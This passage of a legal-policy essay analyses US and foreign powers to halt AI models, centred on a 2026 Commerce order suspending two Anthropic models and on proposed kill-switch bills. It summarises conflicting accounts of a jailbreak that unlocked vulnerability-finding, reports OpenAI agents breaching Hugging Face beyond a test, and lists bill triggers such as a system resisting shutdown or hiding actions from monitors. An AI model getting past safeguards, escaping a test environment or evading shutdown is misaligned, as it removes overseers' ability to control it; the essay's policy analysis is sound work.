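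In *Save Long Beach Island v. U.S. DOC* (2025), opponents of offshore wind challenged short-term permits that let developers disturb whales and other marine mammals during surveys. Several of the permits had expired. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey dismissed as moot the challenges to expired permits that the government had not renewed, but not the challenges to permits it had renewed on essentially the same terms, as the law firm Bracewell (2025) explains. The opponents still lost, because they could not show that the permits harmed them personally.

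A company that wins early may still leave little for the next one to cite. If a case becomes moot on appeal, the appeals court often cancels the lower court's judgment, a practice that dates from *United States v. Munsingwear* (1950). The four judges in the wind cases gave their reasons orally, and Walker's written order is two pages long. When Empire Wind asked for final judgment in May 2026, it had to attach transcripts of the five hearings to show Judge Nichols what he and the other judges had said.

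## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government issued an order that took two AI models out of use, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both made by the American company Anthropic. The government withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it. It seems to be the first US order to have this effect on a model the public was already using. Anthropic had launched both models on June 9, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*.

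Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were Anthropic's most powerful models, and Fable 5 was the one meant for general release. Ghaffary and Eastland explain in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Fable 5's safeguards passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different Claude model. The government worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its built-in restrictions. A user who jailbroke Fable 5 might gain access to abilities that Anthropic had tried to block.

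### From launch to withdrawal

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before exporting Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 or giving access to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

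American citizens could still lawfully use both models. But Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it disabled the models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the shutdown also cut off the UK government's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time.

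On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them, and that Lutnick had decided the safeguards were now adequate for some users. Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees without a licence, and to its own foreign staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not extend these exemptions to Fable 5.

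Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. In his third letter, Lutnick wrote that the company had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks associated with the models". It had also agreed to work with the government on standards for future models.

The order covered two models from one company, so it was not a class-wide suspension like the drilling moratorium. Interior had to explain why a danger found on one rig extended to 33 others. Commerce would have had the reverse problem of explaining why it stopped only Anthropic's models for a weakness that other AI models may share.

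### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's account. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein summarises it in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), published three days after the order. According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5. News reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

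Other public reporting, summarised by Mayer Brown, went further and claimed that the partner's researchers had found a way to access Fable's unrestricted abilities, such as discovering "zero-day" vulnerabilities (previously unknown flaws) and writing code that exploits them.

Anthropic disputed almost all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without a jailbreak. It added that the US government, the UK institute and others had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that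 unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities.

Both accounts could be partly true. A technique that finds trivial flaws in one codebase might find serious ones in another, so Anthropic could fairly call the demonstration minor while Amazon's researchers worried about what else the method could do. Somebody could have tested this by giving Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 the same unfamiliar codebases and comparing what each found. Anthropic compared them only on the flaws in the demonstration, and it had an interest in the result. If Amazon was the partner, its stake in Anthropic's success makes it less likely to have exaggerated the danger.

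Anthropic also conceded that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer today, and that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak. The government could cite this as an admission that the safeguards would fail. Anthropic argued instead that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify suspension, the standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry.

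The government had still not publicly explained its concern by June 24, according to The Next Web. The June 12 letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it and published it on June 16. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which a group of House members sent on June 18, relies on public accounts and outside experts to work out which powers Lutnick had used. Commerce does not appear to have published the demonstration, any estimate of how much the jailbreak would help an attacker, or the changes that satisfied it on June 30. It also never publicly explained why a bypass of Fable's safeguards required restricting Mythos 5.

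### The legal basis and the objections to it

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, a notice that one company now needs an export licence for a stated item or transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for Commerce, sends such letters fairly often. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* (2026), it usually does so to stop an American firm from selling chips or chip-making equipment to a particular Chinese buyer. The letters take effect at once, with no public comment.

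He cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows Commerce to put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, 15 CFR 744.22, allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

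The most basic objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an "export." Under the regulations, a company that "releases" controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has exported it to the foreigner's own country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Somebody who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the underlying technology is not transferred.

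Commerce could argue that access might leak the technology slowly, because a competitor can sometimes copy much of a model's ability by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the replies, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay argues in response that the regulations already exclude compiled software from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein suggests another possible argument, that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. That theory fits the government's worry better, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

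In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. Critics argue that Congress would not need the bill if Commerce already had the power. Courts give such arguments limited weight, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove a doubt. The three advisory opinions are better evidence for the challenger, because they reflect the view BIS had long held, and a judge could still give that view weight after *Loper Bright*.

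The order had a stronger basis where it applied to Anthropic's own staff. Employees who work directly with the weights handle the technology itself, and Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export controls. He adds that excluding foreign researchers could have barred some of the people needed to fix the problem.

Another objection is that section 744.22 protects against military intelligence services in named countries, while Lutnick applied his order to every foreign person, including Canadians and Anthropic's British testers. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give the military-intelligence finding some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent". Commerce could say that an agent of a hostile government can pose as a Canadian. That might justify strict identity checks, or a short worldwide halt until Anthropic had built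 them, but Lutnick made neither argument in the letter.

Section 4817 has no list of countries and could support a worldwide rule by itself. Congress named informing a person that a licence is required as one kind of interim control. But the section applies to technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with public comment, so a challenger could ask when they identified Anthropic's models that way.

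### Why ordinary review was not available

A company that brought these objections to court would have faced an obstacle that the drillers and the wind developers did not. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821, functions that officials carry out under the Export Control Reform Act are, with narrow exceptions, exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act's review provisions (5 U.S.C. 701 to 706), including the arbitrary-and-capricious test. A judge therefore cannot set aside an export order merely because Commerce ignored an important aspect of the problem or explained its decision badly. The exemption also covers the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment.

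Courts can still hear some claims. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), the Ninth Circuit considered nearly identical wording in an older export statute and said that courts could still hear constitutional claims and claims that the Commerce Secretary had exceeded his authority. The Supreme Court had already held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court.

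The excess-of-authority claim is very hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged Commerce's decision to restrict exports to it over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit held that, because of the exemption, the company had to show that Commerce had violated a specific, clear and mandatory statutory prohibition, which it could not do. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

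This weakens the objections. Under ordinary review, a judge would decide for herself what "export" and "release" mean, and Anthropic or a customer would have a good chance of persuading her. Under the D.C. Circuit's test, the government might win simply because the statute does not clearly exclude remote access. The geographical objection is weaker for the same reason, unless a judge reads the country list in section 744.22 as a clear limit on Commerce.

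A court hearing constitutional claims is not always confined to the administrative record, so the company may be able to obtain documents and testimony. A plaintiff who could plausibly allege retaliation might therefore learn more about the jailbreak than one who could only argue that the order was badly explained.

### Legion LegalTech

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued over the June order, though Anthropic itself did not. The company filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington on June 23. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the order applied directly to its staff. If all its employees had been American, the government could have argued that Anthropic, not Lutnick, had cut the company off.

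Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Section 4821 would have been a direct obstacle to the Administrative Procedure Act claim. Legion also said the model was among the "informational materials" that the emergency-powers statute bars the President from restricting, but Lutnick had not cited that statute.

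Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because ground lost to competitors in such a fast-moving field "cannot be regained after the fact". A judge might have doubted this, since Legion could still use Anthropic's other models. But Legion could probably never have recovered its losses from the government, which would have helped its case in some courts.

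Legion dropped its suit before a judge decided these issues, within days of the news that Commerce had withdrawn the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, July 7, 2026). If the suit had continued, the government would have argued that it was moot, and Legion would have needed the exception for disputes likely to recur. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had already made the practical argument for that exception when he asked what would stop officials from treating OpenAI or anyone else the same way (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*).

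### The "supply chain risk" cases

The courts have said much more about an earlier action against Anthropic. The Department of War wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, War Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security" and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Anthropic filed two suits on March 9, because the department had acted under two statutes and challenges under each go to a different court.

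On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked all three actions (the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the formal designation). Her injunction restored the situation as it stood on February 27 but still allowed the department to lawfully choose another supplier. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

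The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The official who wrote it feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access or change a model once the military has deployed it, and the government produced nothing to contradict this. The government's lawyers then raised the more general concern that nobody can fully see inside an AI model, but they conceded that this was as true of other companies' models.

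The remaining claim was that the department could no longer trust Anthropic, which the memorandum attributed partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated that statement as direct evidence of retaliation against speech. Once a plaintiff shows that protected speech was a substantial motive, the government must prove that it would have acted anyway. Lin found that it had not, largely because its conduct contradicted its stated fear. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to invoke a statute that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On March 4, after the designation, the memorandum's author emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close" to a contract.

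Lin also found no evidence that anyone had considered less intrusive measures, though the statute required Hegseth to determine that none were reasonably available. He had repeated the statute's wording in the record and in six identical notices to congressional committees. Lin further found that the government had not shown any urgency that would excuse it from giving Anthropic notice and a chance to reply first.

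The other suit went to the D.C. Circuit, which hears challenges under the second statute directly. On April 8 a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation during the case. The panel accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). It called the legal questions "novel and difficult" in the order, reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). But the judges thought a financial risk to one company mattered less than avoiding "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

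On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic on the merits, with one judge dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the statute or the Constitution, because balancing the risks of new technology was his responsibility. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

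The two courts applied different statutes, so their rulings do not formally conflict, but they differ on how closely a judge should scrutinize a claim of national security. The D.C. Circuit's view carries more weight as precedent. It binds the trial court where Legion sued, and the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been waiting for that ruling.

### Pretext and selective treatment

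Critics quickly connected the June order to the dispute with the Pentagon. Commerce did not restrict any other developer, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Hegseth welcomed the order on social media as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic "forever".

The evidence of retaliation is nonetheless thinner than it was in California. Lutnick, not Hegseth, made the June decision, and nobody has reported a statement by Lutnick that criticised Anthropic's views. The restrictions ended within three weeks, after talks that both sides described politely. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. The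 request to OpenAI suggests that officials worried about cyber abilities in general. Anthropic received an order with penalties attached, while its main rival received a request, which gives a court even less to review.

A challenger to an export order also could not win merely by showing that the government's stated reason was false. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a citizenship question on the census because the government's reason for it was contrived, but the Court ruled under the Administrative Procedure Act, which section 4821 excludes. The challenger would have to prove a constitutional violation, such as retaliation for speech.

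### What ordinary review would have required

If Congress had not exempted export controls from this kind of review, a judge applying the test used for the drilling moratorium would first have asked for the government's file as it stood on June 12. Sacks's account could not have filled gaps in that file, because he gave it publicly after the order, when he no longer held his White House post. If officials had a written report of the jailbreak and a note that Anthropic had refused to fix it, the order might have survived even though Lutnick's letter mentioned neither. Without those records, the order would probably have failed under the *Chenery* rule, because the court would have had no contemporaneous reason to review.

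She would then have asked how much danger Fable 5 added. Suppose a hacker has a 10% chance of breaking into a hospital's network with GPT-5.5 and a 12% chance with a jailbroken Fable 5. Suspending Fable would lower the hacker's chance from 12% to 10%. Anthropic had raised this point on the day of the order, so Commerce would have had to answer it, either with tests showing that Fable was much more dangerous or with a reason for acting before testing. The government could plausibly have said that it had no time to run tests, because Anthropic had launched the model only three days earlier.

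The order's scope would have been harder to defend. Commerce would have needed to connect the jailbreak to military-intelligence users in the listed countries, then explain why it restricted everyone else and included Mythos 5. The judge would also have looked for narrower measures. Commerce could have given Anthropic a few days to fix the flaw, though according to Sacks it had already asked Anthropic to fix it. It could also have exempted vetted organisations from the start, as it did for Mythos 5 two weeks later. In *Brett Cattle*, the Australian minister lost partly because he had included an exceptions clause in an earlier order and dropped it five days later. Commerce's exception is weaker evidence against it because it came after the original order, and officials may have needed those two weeks to decide whom they could trust.

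Even a judge who found these reasons inadequate might not have restored access at once. If the sealed evidence showed that strangers could use Fable 5 to write working attack code, she could have left the order in force briefly and told Commerce to explain it properly.

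## Existing and proposed powers to stop AI systems

Congress had passed no law for stopping an AI model when Commerce issued its June order, and it still has not. The department "had to awkwardly use an export law", according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) describes a June 2 executive order that set up a voluntary framework for giving officials access to the most capable models 30 days before release. EU law includes powers to stop AI products, and regulators in Italy and California stopped two such products in 2023 under older rules.

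### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives national authorities power over AI systems and the European Commission power over general-purpose models. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-5.5, can do many different tasks. A system is a product built with a model, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants.

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national market surveillance authority must evaluate an AI system if it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act uses the definition of risk in EU product law, which covers products that could harm people to a degree beyond what is reasonable and acceptable in normal or foreseeable use. The definition sets no minimum probability of harm. The authority can order corrective action under Article 79 only if it also finds that the system breaks one of the Act's rules.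 It then orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most.

If the company does too little, the authority can ban the system from its national market. It must tell the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must also restrict the system.

Article 82 covers high-risk AI systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. The Act classes uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control as high-risk. A national authority can require the company to remove the danger, and the Commission then decides whether the measure was justified. The company is like an airline that had done all the required maintenance on its MD-11s before the FAA grounded them. Because the company has broken no rule, the authority's evidence has to be about the danger itself.

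Both articles require the company to correct every copy of the system it has supplied in the EU, but neither imposes any duty on rivals with similar products. The authority must give exact reasons and normally allow the company at least ten working days to reply before it acts. In an emergency it can act first, but it must hear the company soon afterwards. Hesse lost its case over the Biblis reactors partly because it had not heard the operator first.

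Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that the developer of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses such a request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a model's risks only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The clause on withdrawing a model contains no such condition, so the Commission could argue that it needs only to show that withdrawal is necessary and appropriate. A developer would reply that it makes no sense to demand less evidence for the harsher measure. EU courts would test a withdrawal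 for proportionality in any case, so the developer seems to have the better argument, at least when the Commission's reason is that the model is dangerous rather than that the developer broke a rule.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models only in August 2026, so the courts have not had time to settle the point. They may not need to in a given case, because the Commission's AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make the developer's promises binding.

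A developer who also cited the maize cases would have a weak argument, because EU experts had assessed the maize, whereas a general-purpose model needs no approval in the EU before its release. A court has less reason to trust the developer's own safety tests than an independent assessment.

### Italy's limit on ChatGPT

Italy used data protection law to stop a chatbot before the EU's AI Act existed. On March 20, 2023, a software bug in ChatGPT exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. The authority's president issued the order alone as an urgent measure. Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows a data protection authority to impose a temporary or permanent limit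 on processing, including a ban.

The Garante mentioned the leak, but its main complaints were about how OpenAI ran the service. OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, and the Garante saw no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train the model. ChatGPT also gave false information about real people and did not check users' ages. An official could establish most of this by reading the privacy policy and trying the product. The Garante did not have to estimate how likely another leak was, because its power depends on a breach of privacy rules and does not require a particular level of danger.

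OpenAI blocked Italian users of ChatGPT after an order from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. On April 11, 2023, the Garante listed requirements for the company to meet by the end of the month, including publishing a clearer notice, letting people object to the use of their data for training, and asking users their age. OpenAI restored ChatGPT on April 28, about four weeks after blocking it. It negotiated with the Garante instead of asking a court to block the order, so the case shows little about how much evidence a judge would have required.

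The order applied only to OpenAI, although other developers also trained models on text from the internet. The Garante has dealt with such companies one at a time. It had already limited the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023, and it limited the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. Because the order covered one company, Italian users could switch to another product, so it was less burdensome than a halt on all chatbots would have been. But if the problem was how the whole industry collected data, stopping one company did little to solve it.

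### California and Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

On October 24 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless cars for the public and to test them without a safety driver. The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date. The department acted mainly because it found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the department, Cruise at first showed officials only the video up to the car's initial stop. Cruise said it had shown them the whole recording.

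Waymo's driverless cars kept running in the same city during Cruise's suspension. Limiting the suspension to Cruise was easy to justify because every Cruise car ran the same driving software, and Waymo had written its own. Copies of a program are more alike than aircraft of one model, because every copy has the same errors from the first day. In November, Cruise effectively confirmed that its cars shared a fault when it recalled the software in 950 of them. The finding about the video also applied only to Cruise.

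Without suspending anything, the department could have asked Waymo whether its cars would also move off with a person underneath. If Waymo had been unable to answer, the case for a wider halt would have been much stronger.

The state could suspend Cruise's permit, but a company normally needs no permit to release a chatbot in the United States. A regulator therefore needs some other power to stop a chatbot, and members of Congress proposed two versions of such a power in July 2026.

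### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill covers AI systems trained with more than $100 million of computing at market prices. Companies that sell access to such a system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year would have to keep the ability to cut off users and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it.

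The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident "has occurred". The order would have to be proportionate and could go as far as a complete shutdown. Four kinds of event count as incidents:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
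- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

This trigger requires an event that has already happened. The Secretary would not have to show that another incident is likely, the kind of prediction that Interior failed to explain in the drilling case. But she could not act on a warning alone, however serious. The bill uses the words "credible risk" only in a passage about the shutdown tools that companies may have to build, not in the emergency power. Yet in Lieu's press release, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

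Some of the events are also minor. Read literally, the definition covers a travel assistant that keeps booking the cheapest flight when its operator wanted the fastest, because the assistant has pursued an unintended goal. A judge would probably read it more narrowly, since it also mentions critical infrastructure and other high-stakes settings. Even under the literal reading, a shutdown would be disproportionate to that error.

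Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems caused by two recent incidents, the jailbreak of Anthropic's models and the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The bill may cover neither, because an incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test with an unreleased OpenAI model. The jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 came from researchers, whose work may also count as testing, and nobody has publicly shown that an attack followed.

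Lieu's answer on Hugging Face is reasonable, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and an agent that has broken into another company's network is no longer in one. But the phrase "other structured testing" has no such limit, so a court could rule either way. Congress could settle this by excluding only events that stay inside the test.

The revenue threshold may exclude new models. A company qualifies only if it earned $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the individual model, Anthropic would not have qualified through Fable 5 on the day of the June order, because it had launched the model three days earlier. The department could avoid this by reading the phrase to mean all of a company's covered systems together, or by changing the definitions, which it would have to update every year.

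A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours. The Secretary would have five days to answer, after which an unanswered request would count as refused. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days without asking for reconsideration first. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and the company could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying it. The bill does not set a standard of review, so the judges would probably apply the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious test.

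Unlike the offshore wind suspensions, these orders would have no end date, and the bill does not require the Secretary to lift an order once the danger has passed. The company would have to ask her to lift it, then sue if she refused. A customer that depended on the model would have even less protection, since the review provision mentions only the company that received the order.

The order applies only to "the covered entity at issue". If one company's model hid its actions from a monitor and a rival's model was likely to do the same, the Secretary could not stop the rival's model until it had its own incident.

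In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on January 3; otherwise he will have to reintroduce it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), is much more detailed about evidence. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) wrote it. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model, including its development and internal use, if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if no accident has happened.

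A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will contribute substantially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, autonomously committing a cyberattack or serious crime, or evading control. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill's strongest provisions apply only to catastrophic risks.

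The bill's threshold is easier to meet than it sounds, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the harm itself does not have to be imminent. Suppose Commerce finds a one in 1,000 chance that a model will help somebody kill 100 people within the next ten years. Under the "imminent hazard" test for pesticides, that chance would be far too small and too remote. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could argue that the risk exists today and is material because of the number of people who might die. After *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves what "material" means, and some would want a higher probability.

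Commerce would also not have to weigh users' losses. The bill's emergency provision does not mention a model's benefits, although the bill's standard for how much a developer must reduce risk involves comparing benefits with risks. In that respect, the power is broader than the one over pesticides.

The procedure limits Commerce more than the threshold does. The Secretary can begin with a provisional order based only on a preliminary determination. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why the danger is too urgent for that. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and he cannot issue a similar one unless the facts are materially different. Under that rule, Salazar could not have replaced his first drilling moratorium with a nearly identical one.

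The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and a ruling is due within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, Commerce must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and hand over everything it relied on. The bill does not define adequate evidence. In federal contracting, the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less than proof that something is more likely than not. If judges adopt that meaning, Commerce's burden will be light. The duty to hand over the evidence may matter more than the standard of proof, since it has no exception for classified material and the wind developers' lawyers never saw the assessment used to stop their projects.

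A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding that gives its factual basis. Commerce can renew the order only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. It must state in every order the conditions for lifting the restrictions, and must lift them once the developer meets those conditions or the danger has passed. It can also limit an order to certain users, uses or ways of accessing the model. The bill would allow, but not require, the kind of exceptions that the Australian minister left out of his cattle ban.

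The weakest part of the bill is that no court could review or block a provisional order until Commerce had replaced it with a final one. The five wind developers all won their injunctions within 42 days, but under this bill they could all still have been waiting to see a judge. An order as short as Commerce's in June could end without any court being able to examine the evidence.

The bill's exception for constitutional claims covers only claims that the law itself, or the Secretary's "structure or authority", violates the Constitution. A developer who thinks that Commerce punished it for its opinions would instead be challenging a single order. A court might still hear that claim under *Webster v. Doe*, but Congress would do better to state in the bill that courts can hear such claims.

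After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The court would apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test, so an order could survive even if the judge thought the evidence weak, as in *Dow*.

Unless Commerce decides otherwise, an order under the FRONTIER Act also covers versions made by modifying the model's weights and later models trained largely on its outputs. This resembles the aviation rule about aircraft of one type design, except that Congress would presume the shared fault and Commerce would not have to find it. The presumption is sensible for a lightly modified copy but weaker for a new model trained on the old one's outputs, which might pick up its knowledge without its flaws. The order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so a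 rival who had independently copied the model's abilities could probably continue operating.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, Commerce could not have used export controls on that ground. It might still have used them by citing a lesser danger, such as foreign spying, because the ban depends on the reason the government gives.

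*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The reported changes concern state laws, incident reports and audits, not the emergency power. By late November, Trahan had released a summary of the new version but no text.

### Other proposals

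Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require a judge to decide before a model is halted. The Commerce Department could ask the federal district court in Washington to halt a model, and no other part of the government could suspend one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays an October Politico report. The government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

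Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making such orders harder to obtain, after what happened to it in June. Courts can act quickly when lives are at stake, which weakens the usual objection that asking a judge first causes delay. In 1979, eleven days after the Chicago crash, a judge ordered the government to ground the DC-10. However, a judge could not rule sensibly without the government's analysis, and the government often has none in the first days after an incident.

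On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors have not yet turned the outline into a bill, so a court has no statutory wording to interpret.

California has gone further than Congress on reporting but cannot order a shutdown. Its frontier model law, *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published by the state's Government Operations Agency on November 16, 2026, recommends adding an emergency power.

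A California proposal would let state officials halt an AI model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people would lose control of it (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, summarising the Anadolu news agency). The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to block it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The reported terms set no fixed expiry date.

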